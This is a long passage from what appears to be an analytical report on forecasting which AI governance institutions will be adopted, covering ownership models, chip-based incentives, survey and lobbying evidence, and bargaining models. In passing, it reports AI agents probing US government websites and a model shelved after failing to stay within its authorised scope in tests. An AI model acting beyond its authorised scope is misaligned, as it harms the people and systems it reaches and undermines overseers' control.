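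| Model | Who would have to agree | Hardest concession | Evidence of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated private enterprise | Lawmakers, for any new rules | Companies accept limits | It is the present arrangement |
| Open global investment | Companies, investors, US government | Washington limits its own power to take over companies | A loose version exists already |
| Manhattan Project for AGI | President, probably Congress and the companies | Companies lose control of their main business | Some legal powers, which experts contest |
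| CERN for AGI | US and partner states | Washington shares control of a strategic technology | Precedents with little military use |
| Intelsat for AGI | US and a few allies | Washington shares decisions on deployment | One commercial precedent and inferred interests |
| UN-led project | Major powers, including the US and China | Leading states give up their lead | None so far |

Bostrom prefers open global investment to projects modelled on Manhattan, CERN or Intelsat, partly on grounds of fairness. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient is about 0.89 for global wealth, and he guesses that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. It would be about 0.96 for an American government project, even if every American had an equal stake, because the project would leave out 95.8% of humanity.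 This is a reason to think open investment would be better, but it gives little reason to expect it, since most of the people left out have no means of blocking an American project.

Bostrom argues separately that his model would be accepted. Wide shareholding would give powerful people in many countries a personal interest in protecting the company's property rights, and foreign rivals could buy in instead of racing. The model also relies on existing company law and property rights. A UN-run project, by contrast, may not suit the people who hold power and money now. Bostrom describes the status quo as an "imperfect and partial approximation" of his model. This is his strongest evidence, because Williamson and Jupille et al. would both expect actors to stay close to what they have.

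However, the evidence supports only the loose version, in which private companies stay in charge and foreigners own some of the shares. In the full version, the US government would promise not to nationalise the leading AGI company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. Foreign governments, including rivals, could each buy shares up to a high limit, such as 20%. Bostrom gives reasons why investors would like these promises, but no evidence that officials in Washington would make them. He also accepts that a rival such as China might pursue its own project even if it had invested heavily and trusted the American promises. The loose version seems safe to forecast, but a binding American commitment against expropriation is much less likely and needs its own forecast.

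Bostrom thinks his model compares particularly well if AGI is close, because treaties and new organisations take time. Forecasters can use this to predict that the less time there is, the more the existing arrangement should be favoured. The argument is stronger when the alternative is a CERN or an Intelsat than when it is a Manhattan Project, because a frightened president might try to take control of the companies by order, without waiting for a treaty.

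Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) calls William MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" "unusually feasible", but only in comparison with other international AGI projects. The plan could be the most feasible of these projects and still have little chance against private enterprise.

The plan is feasible mainly because the United States would have to give up little. It would hold 52% of the votes and host half the data centres. The other founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with the United States, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Together, these eight would hold 15% of the equity. Forethought argues that the United States would still control the vast majority of what happens.

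Counting decisions may give the wrong impression, though, because the United States could not make the major ones alone. These include decisions about the basic values and rules built into the models, the release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment, and each would need the agreement of at least five other founders. Every founder would also have access to kill switches for the data centres, and the weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders. These safeguards address the allies' fear of an American takeover, but they require a large concession from Washington, which would share control over whether to use the most powerful technology it had ever paid for.

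Besides offering money, talent and chips, the allies could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project. Forethought argues that even unlikely threats may be enough, since the allies would be asking for so little.

Whether the plan would save the US government money depends on what would happen without it. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, so the American share of such a run would be at least $520 billion. That is much less than the government would pay to fund everything itself, but it is an enormous new expense if the alternative is private development, which companies and their investors pay for. The plan would also stop American companies from training frontier models for AI research outside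 the project, which would give any company that failed to win a contract a strong reason to oppose it.

An intelligence explosion might change these calculations. Forethought thinks that American leaders who expected one would make much larger sacrifices, and that allies who feared losing all their power would make more serious threats. But the same leaders would probably also value winning alone more. Forethought concentrates on the allies' power to do harm, but expecting an intelligence explosion makes a joint project more likely only if it increases that power more than it increases the appeal of going it alone.

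### Access to chips as an incentive

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a more specific incentive: making access to the most advanced AI chips conditional on accepting an institution. These chips are necessary for training frontier models and running them at scale, and only a few companies can make them. Each of the sensitive items that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. The chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so those governments can impose the condition if they act together.

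Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips depend on accepting oversight. A government could refuse large concentrations of chips to a company that rejected domestic oversight. An International AI Agency would set standards and check compliance, and members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would not export large quantities of advanced chips to countries that failed the agency's checks. A US-led partnership of allied governments and companies might then carry out frontier training itself, perhaps requiring its members to join the chips agreement first. Stockpiling would not help a country that refused to join the agreement, because chips go out of date within a few years and sometimes within months.

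The mechanism works by worsening a country's outside option. Before the agreement exists, a country can refuse inspections and still buy chips, but afterwards it loses the chips if it refuses. Belfield notes that countries would then have a reason to join even if they had not originally agreed with the scheme. Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) describes the general pattern, in which powerful states go ahead without the others, the old status quo disappears, and the rest join an institution that leaves them worse off than before it existed. A forecaster should therefore measure an outside option as it will be after others have moved. In the invented example, an allied country might be getting 3 today but only 1 once the chip producers have formed their club, and would then accept an offer of 2.

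Access to chips is a good incentive for importers to join the agreement. It does less to explain why producers would set it up, since they would be giving up sales. To explain the producers' motives, Belfield relies on alliance politics, shared concern about China and a growing fear of dangerous AI being built elsewhere. The United States designs the leading chips and leads the existing export controls, so no other country can easily use chips to bring it in, except perhaps the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose machines and factories it needs.

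The evidence here is better than for the ownership models because the producers have already acted. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, and several allies joined in. This shows that producers will withhold chips from a rival at Washington's request, but it is weaker evidence that they would withhold them from friendly customers whose AI regulation fell short. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might object to such limits.

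For China, the incentive to join would be regaining legal access to the best chips. But Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the export controls and fears of espionage. The offer also loses value as Chinese chips improve. In 2024, Belfield judged Chinese self-sufficiency to be years if not decades away, and the whole scheme would suffer if he was wrong. Some of the scheme's other assumptions have already weakened. He expected the agency to grow out of the network of AI safety institutes, but the United States has since repurposed its institute and the network has dropped "safety" from its name.

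Belfield's treatment of the US-led partnership distinguishes unusually clearly between how good an arrangement is and whether it would be accepted. He ranks it against a private project and a national project on seven properties. The table below groups properties with the same rankings.

| Type of project | Legitimacy, safety | Security | Avoiding rivalry, conflict and misuse | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
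| Allied partnership | First | Second | First | Third |
| National project | Second | First | Third | Second |
| Private project | Third | Third | Second | First |

The partnership ranks last on feasibility, the property that matters most to a forecaster, even though it has the best total across all seven properties. Its ranks add up to 10, against 16 each for the private and national projects, where lower is better (Belfield does not add them up himself). This doesn't contradict Forethought's "unusually feasible", because Forethought was comparing international projects with one another, while Belfield compares one with private and national projects. Belfield's comparison is more useful for predicting who will own frontier development. His evidence that a private project is feasible is that several exist.

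Belfield also examines what the allies could do if the United States refused to include them. They could try to build their own project with Dutch and East Asian chips, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap Canadian, French and Scandinavian energy. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence against China, and he doubts that Britain or France could replace it. This leaves the allies with some leverage but a poor outside option. He therefore expects a partnership in which the US government makes the decisions but consults the others, who have the right to leave. Forethought would give much the same countries a joint veto over deployment. If Belfield is right about their alternatives, they could not obtain a veto by bargaining and would get one only if the US government saw some advantage in limiting its own power.

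### Objections to the method

Critics often complain that the approach explains institutions by their usefulness. It is easy to find a problem that an institution solves and conclude that the institution exists because of that problem. Such an account overlooks useful institutions that nobody created. *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger 2016) calls rational-design explanations for the spread of informal organisations "weak and incomplete", and its title suggests that it looks to preferences and power instead.

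The dispute affects forecasts for AI, where most international arrangements so far are informal. A design theorist might say that governments prefer loose arrangements because the technology changes quickly. If so, binding agreements should become more common as the technology settles down. A sceptic might say that American presidents avoid treaties because they need two-thirds of the Senate to approve one, in which case binding agreements are unlikely to become more common until American politics changes. The record so far fits both explanations.

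Koremenos and colleagues reply that states would hardly bother with long and contested negotiations over institutions if the design didn't matter to them. They also concede that many attempts at design fail through misunderstanding or error. The acceptance condition answers part of the complaint, because it requires an institution to be useful to each actor with a veto, rather than to the world in general. It still can't detect a deal that everyone would accept but nobody gets round to making.

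There may also be several stable outcomes. Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 3 if both publish full safety evaluations and 2 if neither does. If only one publishes, it gets 0 because it reveals secrets to its rival, and the rival gets 2. Both publishing and neither publishing are stable outcomes, since neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. An analyst who knew all the payoffs still couldn't say which of the two would occur. Koremenos and colleagues count this problem among the main obstacles to cooperation.

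In practice, forecasters can start from the current equilibrium and ask what would move the actors out of it. Here, a fine of 3 for failing to publish would be enough, because each developer would then be better off publishing regardless of what its rival did. The analysis can therefore support a conditional forecast (publication becomes standard if a legislature imposes a large enough fine) more easily than an unconditional one.

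Power and history might determine which institution states adopt, regardless of what it is good for. Koremenos and colleagues point out that Japan and Germany still have no permanent seats on the UN Security Council because of a decision made in 1944–45. They see this as a reason for states to design institutions carefully, since they may have to live with the result for decades. The acceptance condition includes power as vetoes and outside options, and history as the difficulty of switching.

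This reply is correct, but an analyst who can choose the outside options after the event can explain any outcome. For example, the analyst can say that the United States' outside option was worse than it looked if it joins a project, or better if it refuses. The method is testable only if the analyst writes down the actors, their vetoes and their approximate payoffs beforehand. None of the comparisons by Bostrom, Forethought or Belfield does this in enough detail to be scored. Belfield's ranking comes closest, but his feasibility ranks are his own judgement. The obvious improvement is to measure what the actors want.

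The arrangement that is eventually adopted may also be missing from the list of options. In the invented example, a trade deal that guaranteed chips for the United States and cheap AI access for the allies might be worth 9 to the United States and 7 to the allies. Both would prefer it to the joint project with a transfer, but an analyst who had considered only joint projects and regulated companies would have missed it. Belfield wrote in 2024 that there were only three alternatives for developing advanced AI: big technology companies, national governments or a US-led allied project. Bostrom published his proposal for open global investment the following year. It is arguably a version of the first alternative, but its foreign shareholders and limits on expropriation would make it a very different institution.

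A forecaster can use Jupille, Mattli and Snidal's sequence to generate options, by listing the existing bodies that deal with AI, chips, trade or dangerous technologies and asking what each could do with its current powers, then with a modest amendment. This would have put trade negotiations on the list of possible venues for a US–China dialogue, even if nobody had recommended them. The forecaster should still assign some probability to "something else", and 5% is probably too little given how often governments have surprised people on AI.

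## Evidence on what governments, companies and the public want

Researchers can measure the preferences on which the acceptance condition depends by coding what organisations tell officials, running surveys, or observing what actors do when a choice requires them to give something up. This evidence is better than a guess, though few people collected it for forecasting.

### Four assumptions about preferences

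Most forecasts assume that each actor is a single unit with stable preferences, that its statements are sincere, and that the forecaster knows what the actor wants. Each of these four assumptions is sometimes false.

Forecasters who treat an actor as a single unit overlook the people inside it who can block a deal, so they will usually overstate the chance of adoption. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and many of them promised closer oversight of AI companies. But some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

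If governments, companies or the public change what they want, a forecast based on their earlier positions goes out of date without anyone noticing. This matters most for distant deadlines. A prediction about 2030 based on today's positions assumes they will last for years, and the forecaster will be too confident if they don't.

Insincere statements can make support for a rule or agreement look stronger or weaker than it is. A company may praise regulation because opposing it looks bad, and a forecaster who believes the praise will predict rules that the company's lobbyists are trying to weaken. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, describe technology executives calling for AI rules while businesses lobbied for laxer ones. Negotiators may also exaggerate their objections to get better terms, which makes a deal look less likely than it is.

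The last assumption makes forecasts look more precise than they are. In the invented example, the United States got 8 from the joint project with a transfer and 7 from regulated companies. An error of 2 in either figure could reverse the prediction, and nobody knows a president's preferences that precisely.

### Consultations and surveys of experts

The European Commission held a public consultation on AI regulation between February and June 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. It received 1,216 submissions. Tallberg and colleagues removed those from private citizens, from outside the EU and from organisations they couldn't identify, which left 505.

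They then averaged each organisation's answers to two sets of questions, on scales from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). One set asked about concerns such as discrimination and safety risks. The other asked about mandatory requirements, including good training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The table gives the average that their statistical model predicts for each group.

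| Type of organisation | Submissions | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted weaker rules than everyone else, but their score of 4.18 out of 5 still shows strong support. Technology firms scored 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a gap too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. Businesses and everyone else disagreed more in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

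The consultation was a good guide to the content of the law but a poor one to its timing. Most of the requirements in the questionnaire resemble the duties that the AI Act sets for high-risk uses, but the EU postponed those duties in 2026. The five-point scale of importance let organisations ask for everything without saying what they would give up or how long they would wait. The answers date from more than two years before ChatGPT and come only from organisations that chose to respond. Tallberg and colleagues are cautious about generalising beyond the participants.

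Surveys of AI experts have a different weakness. The respondents probably mean what they say, but most of them have no veto over policy. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues sent 50 statements about what AGI developers should do to 92 experts from laboratories, universities and civil society. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed at least somewhat that developers should have third parties audit their models. Three years later, Californian law still didn't require such audits.

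Officials are closer than the public to decisions about AI governance. Hatz and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, and found that support for regulating AI had grown to a majority among Republicans. Local officials don't vote on federal law, so the survey is less useful for forecasting it than as evidence that officials' views can shift within a year.

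### Conjoint experiments

If a pollster asks whether people support an international AI agency, respondents will imagine different agencies. The pollster can't tell whether an answer was produced by the thought of inspectors, a high cost or some other feature.

In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two institutions whose features vary at random. Suppose half of the institutions have inspectors. Because inspectors are assigned at random, the institutions with and without them will on average have the same costs, members and other features. If respondents choose 55% of the institutions with inspectors and 45% of those without, the inspectors account for the ten-point gap, apart from sampling error. *International climate adaptation assistance*, a Swiss study that used the method, adds that respondents feel less pressure to give a socially acceptable answer, because each choice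 involves trade-offs among several features.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

- its purpose was either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation;
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop it;
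- it would apply either nationally or internationally.

Respondents made three choices each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. A focus on safety rather than innovation had the largest effect, raising the chance that respondents chose a proposal by 12 percentage points. The preferences for government authorities over technology firms and for international over national rules were each only about 3 points.

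The 12-point figure understates how often respondents chose a safety proposal over an innovation proposal. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so half the proposals in those pairs were chosen whatever respondents thought about safety. If respondents chose 56% of all safety proposals, and *w* is the share they chose when the other proposal favoured innovation, then 0.56 = 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *w*, which makes *w* about 0.61. That is a clear majority, but a large minority preferred innovation.

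Results for individual countries matter more than the average when forecasting an international institution, because China and the United States are the countries most able to block an agreement. Respondents in five other countries preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs also cared less about safety relative to innovation, and they presumably resemble officials more than the average person does.

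Respondents also rated each proposal separately, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of the scale. The public would apparently tolerate almost any of these designs. If so, its preferences can have little effect on which one governments adopt.

None of the proposals included a cost. *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012) included costs in a survey of 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent compared four pairs of climate agreements and chose one from each pair. Cost mattered most. Raising what households paid by the equivalent of 0.5% of GDP reduced the probability of support by about 20%. Increasing the number of participating countries from 20 to 80 raised it by about 20%, and increasing the number to 160 added another 10%. Respondents also liked independent monitoring and low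 sanctions for countries that missed their targets. Support for AI safety might also look weaker if respondents had to accept more expensive services or slower growth in return.

*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared survey experiments with referendums that some Swiss municipalities used to hold on individual applications for citizenship. The experiments asked about similar applicants, and their results came close to the effects that applicants' characteristics had in the referendums. Conjoint experiments with paired choices came closest.

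Voters decided those referendums, whereas governments negotiate treaties. The 2015 Paris climate agreement roughly illustrates the difference. Nearly every country joined, as Bechtel and Scheve's respondents would have wanted, but the agreement has no sanctions, which they had also wanted. The governments that might have faced sanctions helped negotiate the text.

### What actors do when it costs them

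Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from someone's choices instead of asking. Lobbying is useful evidence of such preferences because it takes money and effort, and because lobbyists have to object to particular clauses.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, has been fairly consistent on AI regulation. Its European branch told the European Commission in 2020 that strict liability for AI would have a "chilling effect on innovation". In May 2026 the group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). At a debate in December, its chief executive agreed with the other panellists that AI needs more oversight and said he wanted one harmonised national approach (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption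 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His statement doesn't contradict the lobbying, but a forecaster who knew only the statement couldn't tell how the group would react to the next state bill.

Political spending is harder to interpret. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding in 2025 and supported candidates from both parties, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The funding shows how much its backers care about AI policy, but Brockman's preferences aren't necessarily OpenAI's. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), published in TIME after the elections, found that pro-AI groups had struggled to turn their spending into victories.

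Legislators' votes can also be misleading evidence of what they want. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Federal opposition to state AI laws continued after the vote, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them.

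A company may drop a promise when it becomes hard to keep, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

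A company could make the same change as Anthropic even if it had meant the pledge and still cared about safety. Suppose a developer values the outcome at 4 if all the leading developers pause, 3 if none do, and 1 if it pauses alone. It will refuse to pause alone but welcome a joint pause. If it has a large lead, it might value pausing alone at 3.5, because it would probably still be ahead afterwards. The new policy seems to leave room for that case.

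These payoffs would also explain why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to coordinate its pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), only seven months after the company gave up its own pledge. They explain less well why Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in August for several weeks without waiting for its rivals, which it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Perhaps the pause was short and limited enough that acting alone put the company at little disadvantage.

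These payoffs still need to be tested. If they are roughly right, Anthropic should support a binding rule that slows all its main rivals equally and oppose one that leaves some of them out.

### Did preferences change in 2026?

An actor may change its position because its interests have changed, because its beliefs about the risk have changed, or only as a tactic. A forecaster needs to know which, because new interests tend to last and new beliefs should last until new evidence arrives, but an actor can drop a tactic as soon as the pressure on it eases.

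The White House seemed to reverse itself on AI guardrails in September. Trump had rejected them by the 14th, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). On the 29th, he signed the voluntary accord but vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

The Trump administration's other decisions also suggest that its interests stayed the same. The order against state laws came nine months before the accord, and in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still described Trump as bristling at anything that might hinder the industry.

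His beliefs may have shifted a little, since OpenAI disclosed between the two dates that its agents had probed US government websites. But the accord contained no binding terms, and he would probably have wanted one if he had come to see AI as much more dangerous. The simplest explanation is that he changed tactics. Neither event would have surprised a forecaster who assumed throughout that the White House would accept voluntary measures and resist binding ones.

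The laboratories are a more difficult case. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Amodei published his essay, which committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, so even here the laboratories did not all agree.

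These companies' beliefs are more likely to have changed than their interest in revenue. The Hugging Face attack in July gave them new information about their own models, and nothing suggests that they had become less interested in revenue. OpenAI then acted at its own expense, pausing part of its training for two weeks in August and more in September. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI is unlikely to have given up a product launch just to make its speeches more convincing.

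The request for mandatory rules may still have been tactical. OpenAI was facing a Senate inquiry over the attack, and a national law might replace the state laws that technology companies had been fighting for years. The two explanations lead to different predictions about preemption, the power of federal law to override state laws. A company that has become more worried about AI should accept a federal floor, which leaves states free to go further. A company that mainly wants relief from state laws should insist on a federal ceiling, which prevents states from passing stricter rules.

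Congress may soon provide this test. A bipartisan draft would have overridden certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 19 November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revised bill that would leave more protective state laws in force. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast noted that the full text had not appeared. The companies' comments on that text, and their lobbyists' attempts to remove parts of it, will be better evidence of what they want than their statements in September.

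### Why popular proposals fail

An AP-NORC poll in September 2026 found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Results like this are weak evidence that Congress will act, because legislators also consider an issue's salience, meaning how much voters care about it compared with others.

Suppose *N* people vote in a district, a share *s* of them choose a candidate based on AI alone, and a share *p* of those want regulation. A candidate who supports regulation gains a net *N* × *s* × (2*p* − 1) votes. With 100,000 voters, 70% support and 1% voting on the issue, the gain is 400 votes. If a hostile industry can move 1,000 votes with advertising, the candidate does better by opposing regulation, even though most voters want it. If 10% vote on the issue, the gain is 4,000 votes, more than the advertising can move. The calculation assumes that both sides care equally, which probably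 overstates the public's influence, since an industry facing regulation usually cares more than anyone else.

*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared public opinion and law on 39 policies across the American states. State law matched majority opinion only about half the time, and a policy's salience was among the strongest influences on whether it did.

Estimates of how much AI mattered to voters in the 2026 midterms depend on the question asked. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster whom Mills quotes, found that AI drove the vote of only 1%, the lowest share for any option.

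The two results are compatible, because a voter can call any number of issues major. In the exit poll that CBS News (2026) published, roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption major, and about as many said this about the cost of living. When asked for their single most important issue, voters most often named the economy, followed by the state of democracy. The true value of *s* in the formula above is probably much closer to 1% than to 56%.

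In November's local ballots, by contrast, the side opposed to data centres won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. Salience matters much less in a referendum, because the ballot presents the issue to voters directly and no legislator has to weigh it against anything else.

These votes are still poor evidence of public opinion on frontier AI, because most people opposed data centres for reasons other than distrust of AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed building a data centre in their community. Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or its industry. Someone who votes against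 a data centre because of its noise or water use may have no opinion about licensing AI models.

Congress has moved faster on the concerns voters raised than on frontier models. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from data centres' costs. In early December, AP found many proposals on frontier models but no clear consensus on what a final law would contain. Low salience therefore seems to have limited the effect of public opinion in 2026, as expected, although the new Congress doesn't sit until January.

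Legislators might act anyway if they believe that AI won or lost seats, whether or not it did. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after accounting for party and ideology. The issue may have changed how people voted, or Democratic-leaning voters may have picked up the view from their candidates. Trahan's change to the preemption clause, 16 days after the election, is just as ambiguous. She may have been responding to the voters' mood, or her party may only have had less need to concede after winning.

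## Bargaining models that turn actors' positions into predictions

There may be several deals that every party would accept, and the acceptance condition does not determine which one they will choose. Bargaining models calculate a single outcome from what each party wants. Political scientists have used them since the 1980s, mostly to forecast the content of laws and treaties, and have checked some of the results against real decisions.

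### A weighted average of positions

To predict how binding AI audits will be, a forecaster first places the possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, 0 could mean no audits, 50 could mean compulsory audits for the largest developers, and 100 could mean compulsory audits of every frontier model by inspectors who can block its release.

The forecaster then estimates three numbers for each actor: its position on the scale, its influence over the result, and the salience of the issue to it. The simplest prediction is an average of the positions, weighted by influence and salience:

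> predicted outcome = Σ (position × influence × salience) ÷ Σ (influence × salience)

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 100 | 60 | 6,000 |
| European Union | 80 | 50 | 80 | 4,000 |
| China | 40 | 80 | 50 | 4,000 |

The positions multiplied by their weights add up to 600,000. Dividing by the total weight of 14,000 gives a prediction of 42.9, just short of compulsory audits. If an incident moves the US position from 20 to 50, the prediction rises to 55.7, which is high enough for compulsory audits.

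A forecaster who misjudged the US position by the same 30 points would have made the wrong prediction even without an incident. An error in an actor's position moves the prediction by the size of the error multiplied by that actor's share of the total weight. The US share is 43%, so an error of 30 moves the prediction by 12.9. The same error about the EU would move it by only 8.6, so it makes sense to spend most of the research effort on the actors with the most weight.

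If the incident made the United States care more about audits without changing its position, its salience might rise from 60 to 90. The prediction would then fall to 38.8, because the United States prefers weak audits and would push harder for them.

Researchers call this formula the compromise model. It has a theoretical justification in the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over no agreement. Suppose an actor with influence *c*ᵢ, salience *s*ᵢ and position *x*ᵢ loses *s*ᵢ(*x* − *x*ᵢ)² from an outcome *x*, and would lose a much larger amount *D* if the talks failed. If influence serves as bargaining power, the Nash solution maximises the sum of *c*ᵢ log(*D* − *s*ᵢ(*x* − *x*ᵢ)²). When *D* is very large, this is nearly the same as minimising the sum of *c*ᵢ*s*ᵢ(*x* − *x*ᵢ)², and the outcome that minimises that sum is the weighted average.

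Dijkstra, Van Assen and Stokman (2008), in *Outcomes of Collective Decisions With Externalities Predicted*, credit the result to the political scientist Christopher Achen and say it requires that the actors be averse to risk and that failure to agree be very unattractive. The second condition matters a great deal for AI. If no agreement means no audits, the United States in the example is 20 points from its preferred outcome without a deal and 22.9 points from it with the predicted deal, so it would do better to refuse. The formula still gives 42.9 because it produces a number whether or not anyone would sign the deal.

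### The Exchange Model

Governments often give way on one issue to get something on another. Frans Stokman and Reinier van Oosten's Exchange Model starts from the weighted averages and then searches for such trades.

Suppose the same three actors are also negotiating over how freely American companies may sell advanced AI chips abroad, from 0 (no sales) to 100 (no restrictions). The United States is at 20 with a salience of 80, the EU at 80 with a salience of 40, and China at 100 with a salience of 75. Influence stays the same, so the weighted average is 57.5. The model then works as follows:

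1. It looks for two actors on opposite sides of the expected outcome on both issues, with different priorities. Only the United States and the EU qualify. The United States cares more about chips than audits, and the EU cares more about audits than chips.
2. Each gives way on the issue it cares less about. The EU adopts the US position on chips, which lowers the expected outcome there from 57.5 to 50. In return the United States moves from 20 to 35 on audits, which raises the expected outcome from 42.9 to 49.3.
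3. The size of the moves gives both partners the same gain. In points multiplied by salience, the United States gains 600 on chips and loses 386 on audits. The EU gains 514 on audits and loses 300 on chips. Both are 214 better off.
4. When several trades are possible, the model carries out the most profitable one first and removes any that conflict with it.
5. It recalculates the outcomes and begins another round. Actors start the new round somewhere between their old and their negotiated positions, and stay closer to the old one on issues they care about more. Modellers usually run ten rounds.

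The trade leaves China worse off on both issues, with a loss of 884, about twice the combined gain of the other two. Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Paris*, explain that an important actor who loses heavily from trades between others may oppose the whole agreement. This is the closest the Exchange Model comes to forecasting whether a deal will be adopted, rather than what it will contain.

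The model assumes that everyone knows everyone else's positions, priorities and influence, and that partners keep their promises. The equal-gains rule also requires comparing how much different governments value things, which economists have long doubted is possible. Sprinz and colleagues defend the rule partly with experiments in which bargainers tended to choose equal payoffs.

### The Predictioneer's Game

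The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita designed his model for negotiations in which the parties can threaten or hurt one another. It takes the same inputs as the Exchange Model, plus an estimate of each actor's flexibility, and it treats each issue separately. In each round, every actor plays a short game with every other actor, once as first mover and once as second, so 16 actors play 240 games.

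When A moves first against B, the game runs like this:

1. A decides whether to propose that B change its position. If A proposes nothing, B gets the chance to do so.
2. B accepts the proposal or makes a counter-proposal.
3. After a counter-proposal, A either offers a compromise or tries to coerce B, at some cost to both. In AI negotiations, coercion might mean cutting off chips or closing a market.
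4. If A offered a compromise, B can negotiate on that basis or try to coerce A.
5. Whoever faces coercion either retaliates or gives in.

In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita 2011), the players don't know what kind of opponent they have. A "hawk" prefers coercion to compromise, and a "dove" prefers the reverse. A "retaliatory" player fights back under pressure, while a "pacific" one gives in. Each player starts by treating the two types in each pair as equally likely, then revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule as it watches what the others do.

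For example, suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that the United States is a hawk. It expects a hawk to use coercion in the current situation 90% of the time and a dove 30% of the time. If the United States does use coercion, the probability that it is a hawk rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. China may then make a concession in the next round that it would have refused in this one. (These percentages are invented. In the model, they follow from the players' best strategies.)

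After each round, the model averages the players' current positions. The game ends when the average player expects to be worse off by continuing, or when a player with a veto would rather stop. The final prediction combines the average from that round with the averages from the rounds just before and after it.

The players in Bueno de Mesquita's model look only one round ahead because they don't know how long the talks will last, though real negotiators may think several steps ahead. He acknowledges that some of the model's computing rules are arbitrary. He also says the model is unsuitable for outcomes that market forces decide, and less suitable where the same parties meet repeatedly and trade favours. The first limit probably rules out institutions that emerge through competition, such as a practice of publishing safety evaluations because customers expect it.

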